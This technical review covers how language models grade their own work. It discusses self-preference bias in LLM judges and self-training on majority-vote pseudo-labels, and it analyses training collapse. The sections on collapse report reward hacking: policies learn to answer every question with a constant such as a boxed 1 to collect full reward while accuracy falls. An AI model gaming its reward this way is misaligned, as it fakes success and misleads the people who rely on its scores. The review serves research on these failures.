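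Some of this growth in bias doesn't require favoritism, because any judge that makes random mistakes will tend to overrate the answers it picks, whoever wrote them. The program accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, so translations that the model happened to overrate were more likely to be kept. Choosing the translation the model scores highest from several candidates has the same effect, and the bias of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

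Xu and colleagues' paraphrasing test is better evidence that style matters. GPT-4 and Gemini at first scored another system's translations too harshly. After each model rewrote the translations in its own words, their scoring became more lenient, even though the rewriting had lowered the quality.

### Bias or better answers?

A model may also prefer its own answer because it is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers and pairs of responses in which only one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics solution, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when only the other model's solution was correct, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. Strong models therefore usually have good reason to prefer their own answers, but they are poor at recognizing when those answers are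 wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such errors mostly have little to do with authorship. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it isn't favoring itself. On only 20 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it gave the replacements. Llama-3.1-70B showed no extra preference for its own. Across 37,448 comparisons in reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the judges' measured self-preference exceeded their preference for the replacements.

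The effect reversed on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this finding depends on another model's judgment.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) still found self-preference in current models. Eight models each answered 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. The main measure of bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven models minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer 4.5 on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 2.5 places. The table shows results for five of the models.

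| Model | Average rank from all judges | How often it ranked its own answer above a competitor's | Bias (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above almost every competitor's, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its bias is a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Qwen 3.5 ranked its own answers low, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

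This design controls for answer quality, but the only standard of comparison is the other models' grades, because the physicians' review is still incomplete. If the other models underrate GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, some of its apparent bias is accurate grading.

### Shared errors matter more than favoritism

A judge's favoritism toward its own answers is a serious problem when it compares different models. It matters less in self-training, where a bonus that all the candidate answers receive cancels out. A mistake that the policy and judge share still affects the comparison, because it raises the scores of particular wrong answers.

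Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, leaving 63 right and 6 wrong. Training on those answers would be useful, since 91% are correct. If the judge instead makes most of the same mistakes as the model and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, it keeps 63 right and 24 wrong. Only 72% are then correct, barely better than the 70% without filtering.

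Roytburg and colleagues' baseline subtracts the mistakes that the judge would also make when grading another model's answer. That makes sense for measuring favoritism, but a model that passes their test may still be unable to detect its own errors.

Clear instructions don't solve this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models decide whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes (97% of its verdicts were correct). Several other judges showed no significant bias. Shared errors could explain much of GPT-5's result, since a model that can spot a bug is less likely to have written it.

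### Which remedies work?

Giving the writer and judge different contexts worked well in the essay experiment, but that result may not carry over to training. The offline judge's scores had no effect on the essays. In self-rewarding, the judge also scores each answer in a fresh prompt, but the policy is then trained on those scores, so it could still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Hiding the author's name does little to reduce the bias. In Ansari and colleagues' study, revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at 1.26 places.

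Pan and colleagues didn't test a different model as judge. Later work suggests that such a judge should at least come from another family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly judges from four open model families supported the same family's answers. No judge graded its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference averaged 6.7 points across the four families, and controlling for human ratings of quality didn't reduce the effect.

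Familiarity seems to explain part of the family effect. The judges gave each token an average probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect.

Combining judges from several families helps more. On a test of following instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference, and was at least as accurate as each judge alone. The vote wouldn't correct errors that all five families share.

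Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before giving a verdict makes models favor their own answers less. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained to reason at length. With Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently, and Qwen models favored themselves more when they used it. Bias grew less in larger models in both the essay and translation experiments, but Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to favor their own wrong answers.

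Adjusting the judge to match human labels can also give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge tuned on 15 code directories agreed exactly with people 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

External feedback produced the clearest improvement. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a separate evaluation model that was given a correct translation. InstructScore listed the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all produced better translations with this feedback, and showed less bias than with their own. For the sentence about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. GPT-4 could therefore fix the translation once InstructScore had found the errors, but InstructScore needed a correct translation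 to find them.

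## Training on the majority answer: early gains and sudden collapse

A model can also grade its solutions without a judge, by comparing them with one another. This works for questions with a short final answer, such as a number. The model solves the same question many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes a pseudo-label, meaning an answer that training treats as correct. If the solutions y₁ to y_N end in the answers a₁ to a_N, the label and the reward are

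y* = the answer that occurs most often among a₁, …, a_N

r(yᵢ) = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

Majority voting tends to find the right answer because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method to improve a model's answers without training it, and suggested also using it to produce fine-tuning data. PaLM-540B, a Google model, solved 56.5% of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K with one attempt each and 74.4% with voting. Training a model on the majority answers might teach it to solve in one attempt problems that previously took many.

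### One round of fine-tuning

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM-540B on its own majority answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the most common answer. One question asks for the total cost of a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20% tip. Two sample solutions reach $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96, so the researchers keep only the first two.

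After training, PaLM solved 73.5% of the GSM8K test problems in one attempt, almost as many as the 74.4% it had solved by voting before training. Much of this gain looks like sharpening, since the model now usually gave what had already been its most common answer. But accuracy by voting also rose, to 82.1%. Sharpening alone would leave most of the winning answers unchanged, so the model probably learned something from the training questions that helped it on new ones. Accuracy also rose on six benchmarks outside the training set, though some of them closely resembled the training tasks.

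The method didn't check whether a majority answer was right, but an answer was more likely to be correct when more solutions agreed on it. Wrong majority answers therefore usually produced fewer training examples. A question on which 30 of 32 solutions agreed contributed 30 solutions to the training data, compared with 8 if only 8 agreed. The voting also took place before fine-tuning began, so a mistake the model picked up in training couldn't affect the labels.

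People still supplied the questions and the worked examples in the prompts. When PaLM wrote its own training questions from 10 real ones, its single-attempt score rose to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% when people supplied the questions.

### Voting again as the policy changes

In 2025, *TTRL* and Self-Rewarded Training (SRT; Shafayat and colleagues) replaced the single round of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Both reward answers that match the majority and recompute the majority label from the current policy's answers. The labels can therefore improve as the policy does, but a mistake the policy learns gets more votes the next time.

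Suppose 40% of the rollouts for a question give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. The right answer usually wins the vote, and training moves its share toward 100%. If 40% give the wrong answer and 30% the right one, the same procedure moves the right answer's share toward zero.

Reinforcement learning also gives each majority vote less weight as agreement grows. If 8 of 32 rollouts agree, subtracting the average reward gives each of them an advantage of +0.75. If 30 agree, each gets only +0.06. In total, the 8 rollouts push the policy toward their answer about three times as hard as the 30 do. Training therefore concentrates on contested questions, where the majority is most likely to be wrong. Fine-tuning on every majority solution, as Huang and colleagues did, gives those questions less weight.

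With *TTRL*, the model trains on the questions of a test it is about to take, without seeing the answers. It writes 64 solutions per question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. *TTVS* (2026), which uses the same reward, calls it "robust". *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less favorable results for a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model improved on some competition problems, including ones it couldn't solve before. On others, the trained model did badly even though the starting model's vote had been right. The paper attributes this to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities.

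Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call the same problem confirmation bias. To reduce it, they give more weight to solutions in which the model was confident at each step, and they report relative gains of 8% and 13% on two mathematics competitions. But the confidence comes from the same model, so a confident mistake can still receive the most weight.

A fair test of this kind of training is whether it beats majority voting by the untrained model. Shafayat and colleagues made that comparison for SRT and found a noticeable but limited gain over voting.

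### Half a pass of progress, then a collapse

Their main experiments used separate problems for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem, and used all 32 for both the vote and the update. For comparison, they ran the same training with rewards based on the true answers. They measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

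| Training set | Problems | SRT compared with training on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Similar peak, but collapse when training went beyond two passes |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Similar over ten passes |
| DAPO | 17,398 | Similar at first, peak at about 75% of the final supervised result, then collapse |

At its peak, SRT had roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. It closely matched supervised training, which makes sense because whenever the majority answer is right, every rollout gets the same reward that an answer key would give it.

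On DAPO, a large collection of difficult competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems each, about half of one pass through the data. Accuracy then fell steeply, while the average self-made reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. A steep fall in real accuracy while the proxy reward stays high or rises is called training collapse. The run rewarded using true answers kept improving slowly. Since the two runs differed only in the reward, the self-made reward caused the collapse.

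Training on AIME stayed stable, but the run may have ended too early to show a collapse. Ten passes through the 919 problems take about 575 steps, which is around the point where accuracy on DAPO peaked. The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without the specialized mathematics training. It stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

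### The same answer to every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with some unrelated tokens and a final answer of 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote only the word "espionage" and a boxed 1.

A policy that always answers 1 gets the full majority reward on every question, because 1 is the majority answer when all 32 rollouts give it. The same is true of any other constant answer. With an answer key, the policy would earn reward only on problems whose answer is 1. The majority reward also can't correct the policy, because when every rollout gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes no gradient.

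The KL penalty could do little to prevent such a large change because its coefficient was only 0.001. If a policy always gives the same response y to a prompt x, its KL divergence from the base model is −log π₀(y|x), where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives that response. Even if that probability is 10⁻²⁰, the divergence is only 46 and the penalty 0.046. Raising the average reward from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.4, almost nine times the penalty. The actual collapsed responses weren't identical, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

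A model can find this hack without losing its ability to reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows two answers from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The first question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration, and the model correctly calculates the required 68.4 grams of sucrose. The second asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance proportional to its speed, and the model correctly derives τ₀/k. In both cases it then gives 0 as its final answer and receives the full reward.

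The reasoning suggests that the model had not forgotten its chemistry and physics, at least in these two examples. A test that checks only final answers would count both as failures and might give the opposite impression. The meaningless text in the DAPO responses looks worse, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone either.

### Which models benefit?

Rahman and colleagues compared several models and subjects, using 1,024 training questions and a vote among 16 solutions. Their results with the majority reward were mostly negative.

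| Model | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | Improved and stayed stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | Improved |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved temporarily, then collapsed after 500 steps |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Got worse while the training reward rose |

One passage in the paper's appendix attributes the science collapse to Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of the 3B model.

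They conclude that success depends mainly on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. To test this, they continued Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved the model's accuracy, but it didn't when the fine-tuning examples contained only the final solutions. This is good evidence that the starting model matters. However, the researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the preparation gave the model a substantial signal from outside.

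Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on DAPO despite its specialized pretraining, so such pretraining doesn't guarantee stability and may only delay collapse. The two experiments also used different training problems, and Rahman and colleagues had removed those that the model solved in all or none of 16 attempts.

Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of changing labels. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer to each question. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong. These labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the policy couldn't earn more reward by changing its majority answer.

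Shafayat and colleagues found something similar when they had the base model vote once on every DAPO problem, stored the majority answers and trained on those labels. Training was much more stable than with SRT, which recomputes the labels during training, and performance was comparable. Many of the stored labels must have been wrong, but a model that answered 1 to every problem would have been rewarded only where the stored label was 1. Recomputing the labels seems to have brought little benefit and made collapse possible.

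This tolerance for wrong labels may not extend to other models. Llama's results got worse once half the labels were wrong. Earlier studies also found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes improve a model as much as correct ones.

### What happens when the wrong votes are removed?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested the role of wrong labels more directly. They trained three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on DAPO in three ways:

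- with the true answers
- with majority votes
- with majority votes, but giving zero weight to every question on which the vote was wrong

The second run improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly. The share of correct votes had been declining steadily before the sharp fall, as the policy learned wrong answers and then gave them in later votes. The third run remained stable. The same pattern appeared with Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles.

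This is strong evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, because removing them prevented it while the other settings stayed the same. It isn't evidence that a model can train safely on its own votes, because the researchers used the true answers to find the wrong ones. On the remaining questions, the majority reward is identical to the true reward, so the third run was ordinary supervised training on the questions that the majority got right. Removing wrong votes also means that a model giving the same answer to every question would be rewarded only where that answer was correct.

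Together with the fixed-label experiments, this result suggests that collapse needs both wrong labels and a policy that can change them. The next section covers why this feedback only sometimes leads to collapse and how the size of the training set affects this.

### Buying a few true answers

In practice, nobody knows in advance which votes are wrong, but it may be possible to pay experts for some of the answers. Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose which ones to buy. They measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change the training signal:

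s = ‖A − Ã‖

Here A lists the advantages of a question's rollouts under the true answer, and Ã lists them under the majority answer. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two lists. Their algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question.

Suppose 4 of 8 rollouts agree on a wrong answer. If 3 of the others are right, s is 5.3. If none are right, s is only 2.8, because the true answer would remove a bad training signal without providing a good one. When the vote is already correct, s is zero. The answers most worth buying are therefore those to questions where the vote is wrong but a sizable minority of rollouts is right. Under idealized assumptions about the rollouts, the cosine between the update from the vote and the update from the true answer is 1 − s²/16 for 8 rollouts. In the first example it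 is −0.77, so the vote pushes the policy in roughly the opposite direction from the true answer.

Calculating s requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, has to predict it. Two small neural networks look at how the votes are distributed, how long the responses are and what the policy's internal activations look like. For most models, CARE works as follows:

1. The first network estimates how likely each vote is to be right. CARE trains on the 25% it trusts most, with less weight on the less certain ones.
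2. For the other questions, the second network predicts s. CARE buys answers to those with the highest values, up to 20% of all questions.
3. CARE discards the remaining 55%.

The purchased answers also serve as training data for the two networks. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | Votes plus 20% true answers, chosen at random | CARE with 20% true answers | All true answers |
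|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

For the Qwen models, CARE achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement that came from using every true answer, compared with 58% to 70% for votes alone. Adding randomly chosen true answers was no better than adding none when the policy also trained on all the other votes. Training only on the randomly chosen true answers gave better results. So a large part of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding doubtful votes rather than from choosing which true answers to obtain.

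The results on logic puzzles were similar. Qwen3-1.7B solved 3.6% of them after training on votes, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with all the true answers. CARE was set to keep no votes here, so the entire gain came from the true answers it received.

At 20%, CARE uses roughly 3,500 true answers per pass through DAPO. It adds little computation, with the 4-billion-parameter model taking 22.2 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 20.5 hours using randomly chosen true answers and no votes. Training with all the true answers took 28.7 hours because that model learned to write longer responses. With the smallest model, CARE needed 40% of the answers to match full supervision. The researchers only simulated collecting answers, since DAPO already includes them, and didn't test models above 8 billion parameters. They also set the share of trusted votes by hand for each model and task.

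### Stopping before the collapse

Early stopping is a less demanding remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, to choose which version of the policy to keep. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the version chosen this way was also close to the best on the others.

Stopping early in this way is probably worthwhile for anyone who trains on majority votes and has a few hundred answers. But it only preserves what the model gained before the collapse, and on DAPO that was about three-quarters of the supervised result. The CARE comparison suggests a similar limit. Wang and colleagues say they aim to get the best version from each run, so the scores for votes alone are probably from before the collapse, and they still fall well short of full supervision. The test sets whose scores peaked together were all competition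 mathematics, so they can't show whether the same version is best for unrelated abilities, which a later section covers.

The need for validation answers is a more basic difficulty. Part of the case for self-training was that future models will need to learn from problems nobody can solve, which have no answer key even for 1% of the data. A sudden jump in the self-made reward and the KL divergence could serve as a warning without any labels, since both accompanied the collapse on DAPO. But the warning would come when accuracy was already falling, and a slower decline might not produce a jump. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the votes were becoming less accurate well before the collapse, and detecting this requires the true answers.

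Shafayat and colleagues tried one remedy that doesn't require correct answers, which was to train only on the third of DAPO where the base model's solutions agreed most. Over three passes there was no collapse, and accuracy was comparable to supervised training on the full set. Three passes through a third of the data take about as many steps as one pass through all of it, so the run continued well past the point where training on the full dataset had gone wrong. Training was also stable when they used the true answers to select the easiest third. The average reward then quickly rose to about 0.9, which probably left the policy little to gain by gaming the reward. The researchers warn that longer training could still end in collapse. The method also requires questions on which the model mostly agrees with itself, and these are unlikely to include problems beyond human ability.

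## Why the collapse happens: five internal rewards compared

Majority voting is only one way to compute a reward from a policy's own outputs, so another internal reward might avoid the collapse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with five internal rewards. They argue that all five sharpen the model, moving probability toward answers it already favored, and fail when those answers are wrong. Their experiments support much of this, but sharpening alone doesn't explain how accuracy can fall to zero.

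### Five formulas

In the table, y is a response of n tokens, πₜ is the policy's distribution over the next token at position t, and the sums and the product run over all n positions.

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the rollouts, otherwise 0 | Agreement with the other rollouts |
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Next-token distributions far from uniform |
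| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(πₜ) | Next-token distributions with little spread |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σ log πₜ(yₜ) | Tokens that were likely on average |
| Probability | Π πₜ(yₜ) | A response that was likely as a whole |

U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. H is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Despite its name, the trajectory-level reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Intuitor (2025) uses self-certainty as its reward, and RENT (2025) uses token-level entropy. The four confidence rewards don't compare final answers, so in principle they could also score essays or proofs.

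Response length affects these rewards differently. Suppose a response is a single token with a probability of 0.5. Its probability reward is 0.50, and its trajectory-level reward is log 0.5 = −0.69. If the model then adds ten repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability reward falls to 0.45, but the trajectory-level reward rises to −0.07 because the ten near-certain tokens raise the average. The probability reward therefore favors stopping early, and the trajectory-level reward favors padding, whether or not the answer is right.

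### How the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues start from the exact solution that DPO also uses, in which training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) before rescaling. The majority reward is 1 or 0, so if the majority answer starts with probability p, it ends with

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler rule:

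p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

One full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is 2.72 when β = 1. A full step means training to the optimum with the label held fixed, and the next step starts from the new policy. The table shows a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40. In the last column, that answer is wrong, and the right answer starts with probability 0.30.

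| Full steps | Majority answer | Right answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

If the majority is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93%. If it's wrong, accuracy falls from 30% to 3%.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. They also prove that, under these conditions, the final policy produces only responses that reach the first majority answer, in the same proportions as the starting model did. The rate of convergence is e^(−1/β), the fraction of the other answers' probability that remains after each step.

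Real training takes small gradient steps, not the full steps the theorem assumes. The policy still converges as long as each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full step, but not at the theorem's rate. Suppose β = 1, the majority answer starts at a probability of 0.40, and each update covers a tenth of the distance. The other answers then lose about 4% of their probability in the first update and about 6% per update near the end, compared with 63% at the theorem's rate. The proof derives a slower rate for partial steps, but one inequality it uses holds only in the limit, so that rate is also accurate only near the end.

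The description of the final policy is also doubtful, because the proof covers only the total probability of the majority answer. A gradient step can make some solutions more likely relative to others that reach the same answer.

The theorem also applies the KL penalty relative to the latest policy at each step, instead of the original model as is usual. If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, with β = 1 and a fixed label, the label's probability would stop rising at 0.64. But at β = 0.005, the value He and colleagues tried, the optimum multiplies the label's odds by e^200, so the penalty barely limits training. Their standard runs had no KL penalty.

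They checked the theorem on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. Each time, the majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. This is good evidence for what happens when training on one problem with a very reliable vote, but their main runs used 8 rollouts and thousands of problems.

He and colleagues sketch a proof for the confidence rewards, assuming that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. This is true of the probability reward, but not always of the trajectory-level reward. In the padding example, the padded response is less probable but earns a higher trajectory-level reward. They say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. The claim that all internal rewards converge toward sharpening therefore rests more on experiments than on proof.

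### Three patterns of failure

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the full DAPO set, with 64 problems per step. At first, the majority reward matched or even beat training on the true answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the first collapse experiments. With settings tuned separately for each reward, the five rewards failed in three ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the data.
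- With the probability reward, responses became too short.
- With the two entropy rewards, responses filled up with repeated text.

We would expect the last two patterns from the length example. Dividing the reward by length would probably stop responses from shrinking, but the trajectory-level reward already does this, and training on it produced repeated text.

He et al. also varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Making 64 small updates per batch instead of one led to collapse within 20 steps. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but did not collapse during the full pass with 8 or fewer. The KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

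From this they conclude that tuning changes when collapse happens but not whether it does. Self-certainty is a partial exception in their results. It didn't collapse with the KL penalty and stayed stable with every number of rollouts they tried, but it brought little improvement. It may have been stable only because it hardly changed the policy.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether early gains come from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues used the trajectory-level reward to train the model on 25 problems from a mathematics test, with a separate run of 100 passes for each problem. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it started with.

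The result depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two runs that fixed a mistake, that response was usually correct, even though the model's most likely answer was wrong at first. Internal rewards can therefore correct a model when the responses it is most confident in are more accurate than its most likely answer, but this was rare.

Training on one problem also affected others. He et al. took six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The model became more confident in its mistakes on the training problem, yet its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But those two had also turned right when the model trained on them directly, so it may have needed only a small change to solve them.

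### Why the number of problems matters

The researchers then drew random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each with the majority reward for 600 steps. Training stayed stable on the sets of 32 and 128 problems but led to reward hacking on every set of 512 or more. With three random seeds each, training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always did.

Their explanation is that a small training set leads the model to memorize particular answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512, a modest difference given that the first run works and the second fails.

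Repetition may also help make small training sets safe, because they run out of training signal before the model collapses. Each step used 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times with the smallest set, about 38 times with the set of 512, and about once with the largest. With the smallest set, the rollouts soon agreed on nearly every problem, and training on a problem stops once all its rollouts agree.

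This makes test-time training, the approach of *TTRL*, a relatively safe use of internal rewards. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 avoided collapse and improved accuracy on both that test and AIME 2024.

The most surprising experiment used 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong, usually with strong agreement. The majority vote was right on only one or two of them early in training and on none after 100 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. Almost none of the labels were correct, so the gains must have come from something else, such as better formatting or more decisive answers. The experiment had no run with random rewards, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

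### Does sharpening explain the collapse?

Sharpening alone wouldn't bring overall accuracy close to zero. It would make the model settle on the base model's majority answer to each training problem. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in one attempt and its majority answer is right on 40%. Training should lower its accuracy on problems where the majority answer is wrong and raise it where that answer is right, so that overall accuracy rises from 30% to 40% and stays there.

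The actual collapses go much further. By the time Shafayat and colleagues' policy answered 1 to every DAPO problem, the majority answer had changed on nearly all of them, violating the theorem's main assumption.

The measure of collapse that He and colleagues use supports the same conclusion. They record the step at which "reward accuracy", the share of rollouts whose majority reward equals the reward from the true answer, drops below 1%. In the theorem's limit, all rollouts for a problem give its first majority answer, so reward accuracy equals the share of problems on which that answer was right. It could fall below 1% only if almost every first majority answer was wrong. For models that already solve a fair number of the problems, something must have replaced right majorities with wrong ones.

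In one experiment, He and colleagues did hold the labels fixed. They sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 updates using only those responses and their majority labels. The majority reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero. They read this as confirmation that training can reach the predicted end point. I think it's better evidence that something besides sharpening contributed, because the base model could already solve some of the test problems.

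The likely cause is that both the labels and the responses were fixed, so the policy kept learning from text it would no longer generate. Training was much more stable when Shafayat and colleagues stored the labels but sampled new responses at every step.

Other results exceed the predicted limit. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at test time on a small set of competition problems. The base model's majority answer across 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of them, but after training, a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Sharpening each problem separately can't produce these gains or a collapse to one shared answer. In both cases, training on some problems must have changed the answers to others.

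### A bias that all problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, blames the collapse on this coupling between problems. The argument uses a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the policy's probability of answering +. With three rollouts per problem, the average update to the log-odds of + is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

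F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it's below, so each problem on its own moves toward the answer the policy already favors. But problems in a neural network also share parameters. Ding writes the log-odds for problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, while v shifts every problem in the same direction, as a general preference for one number would. λ sets the strength of this shared effect. With N training problems, v gets a training signal from all of them, while each uᵢ gets only the 1/N that comes from its own problem.

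At first, half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, so their pushes on v cancel. Then random sampling nudges v toward +. The problems leaning toward + now push harder and those leaning toward − push less, so v moves further toward +. This feedback works only while p is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Once the policy is more certain than that, the shared bias shrinks.

The outcome depends on whether the individual problems become certain before the shared bias grows large enough to flip them. Adding problems slows the first process but not the second. The critical number of problems is roughly

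N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · log(F*/F₀))

F₀ is the size of F at the policy's starting confidence, F* is its value at the edge of the undecided range (0.096), and the 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ is 0.1 and the policy starts with a probability of 0.62 on its favored answers, F₀ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536, and it fell to 189 when the starting probability was 0.54 and rose to 8,740 when it was 0.75. In the runs that collapsed, the majority reward went to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing.

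Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version, designed to cancel any shift common to all inputs, never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse, and stronger biases made it collapse more often. This is strong causal evidence, but only for a tiny network and a question with two answers.

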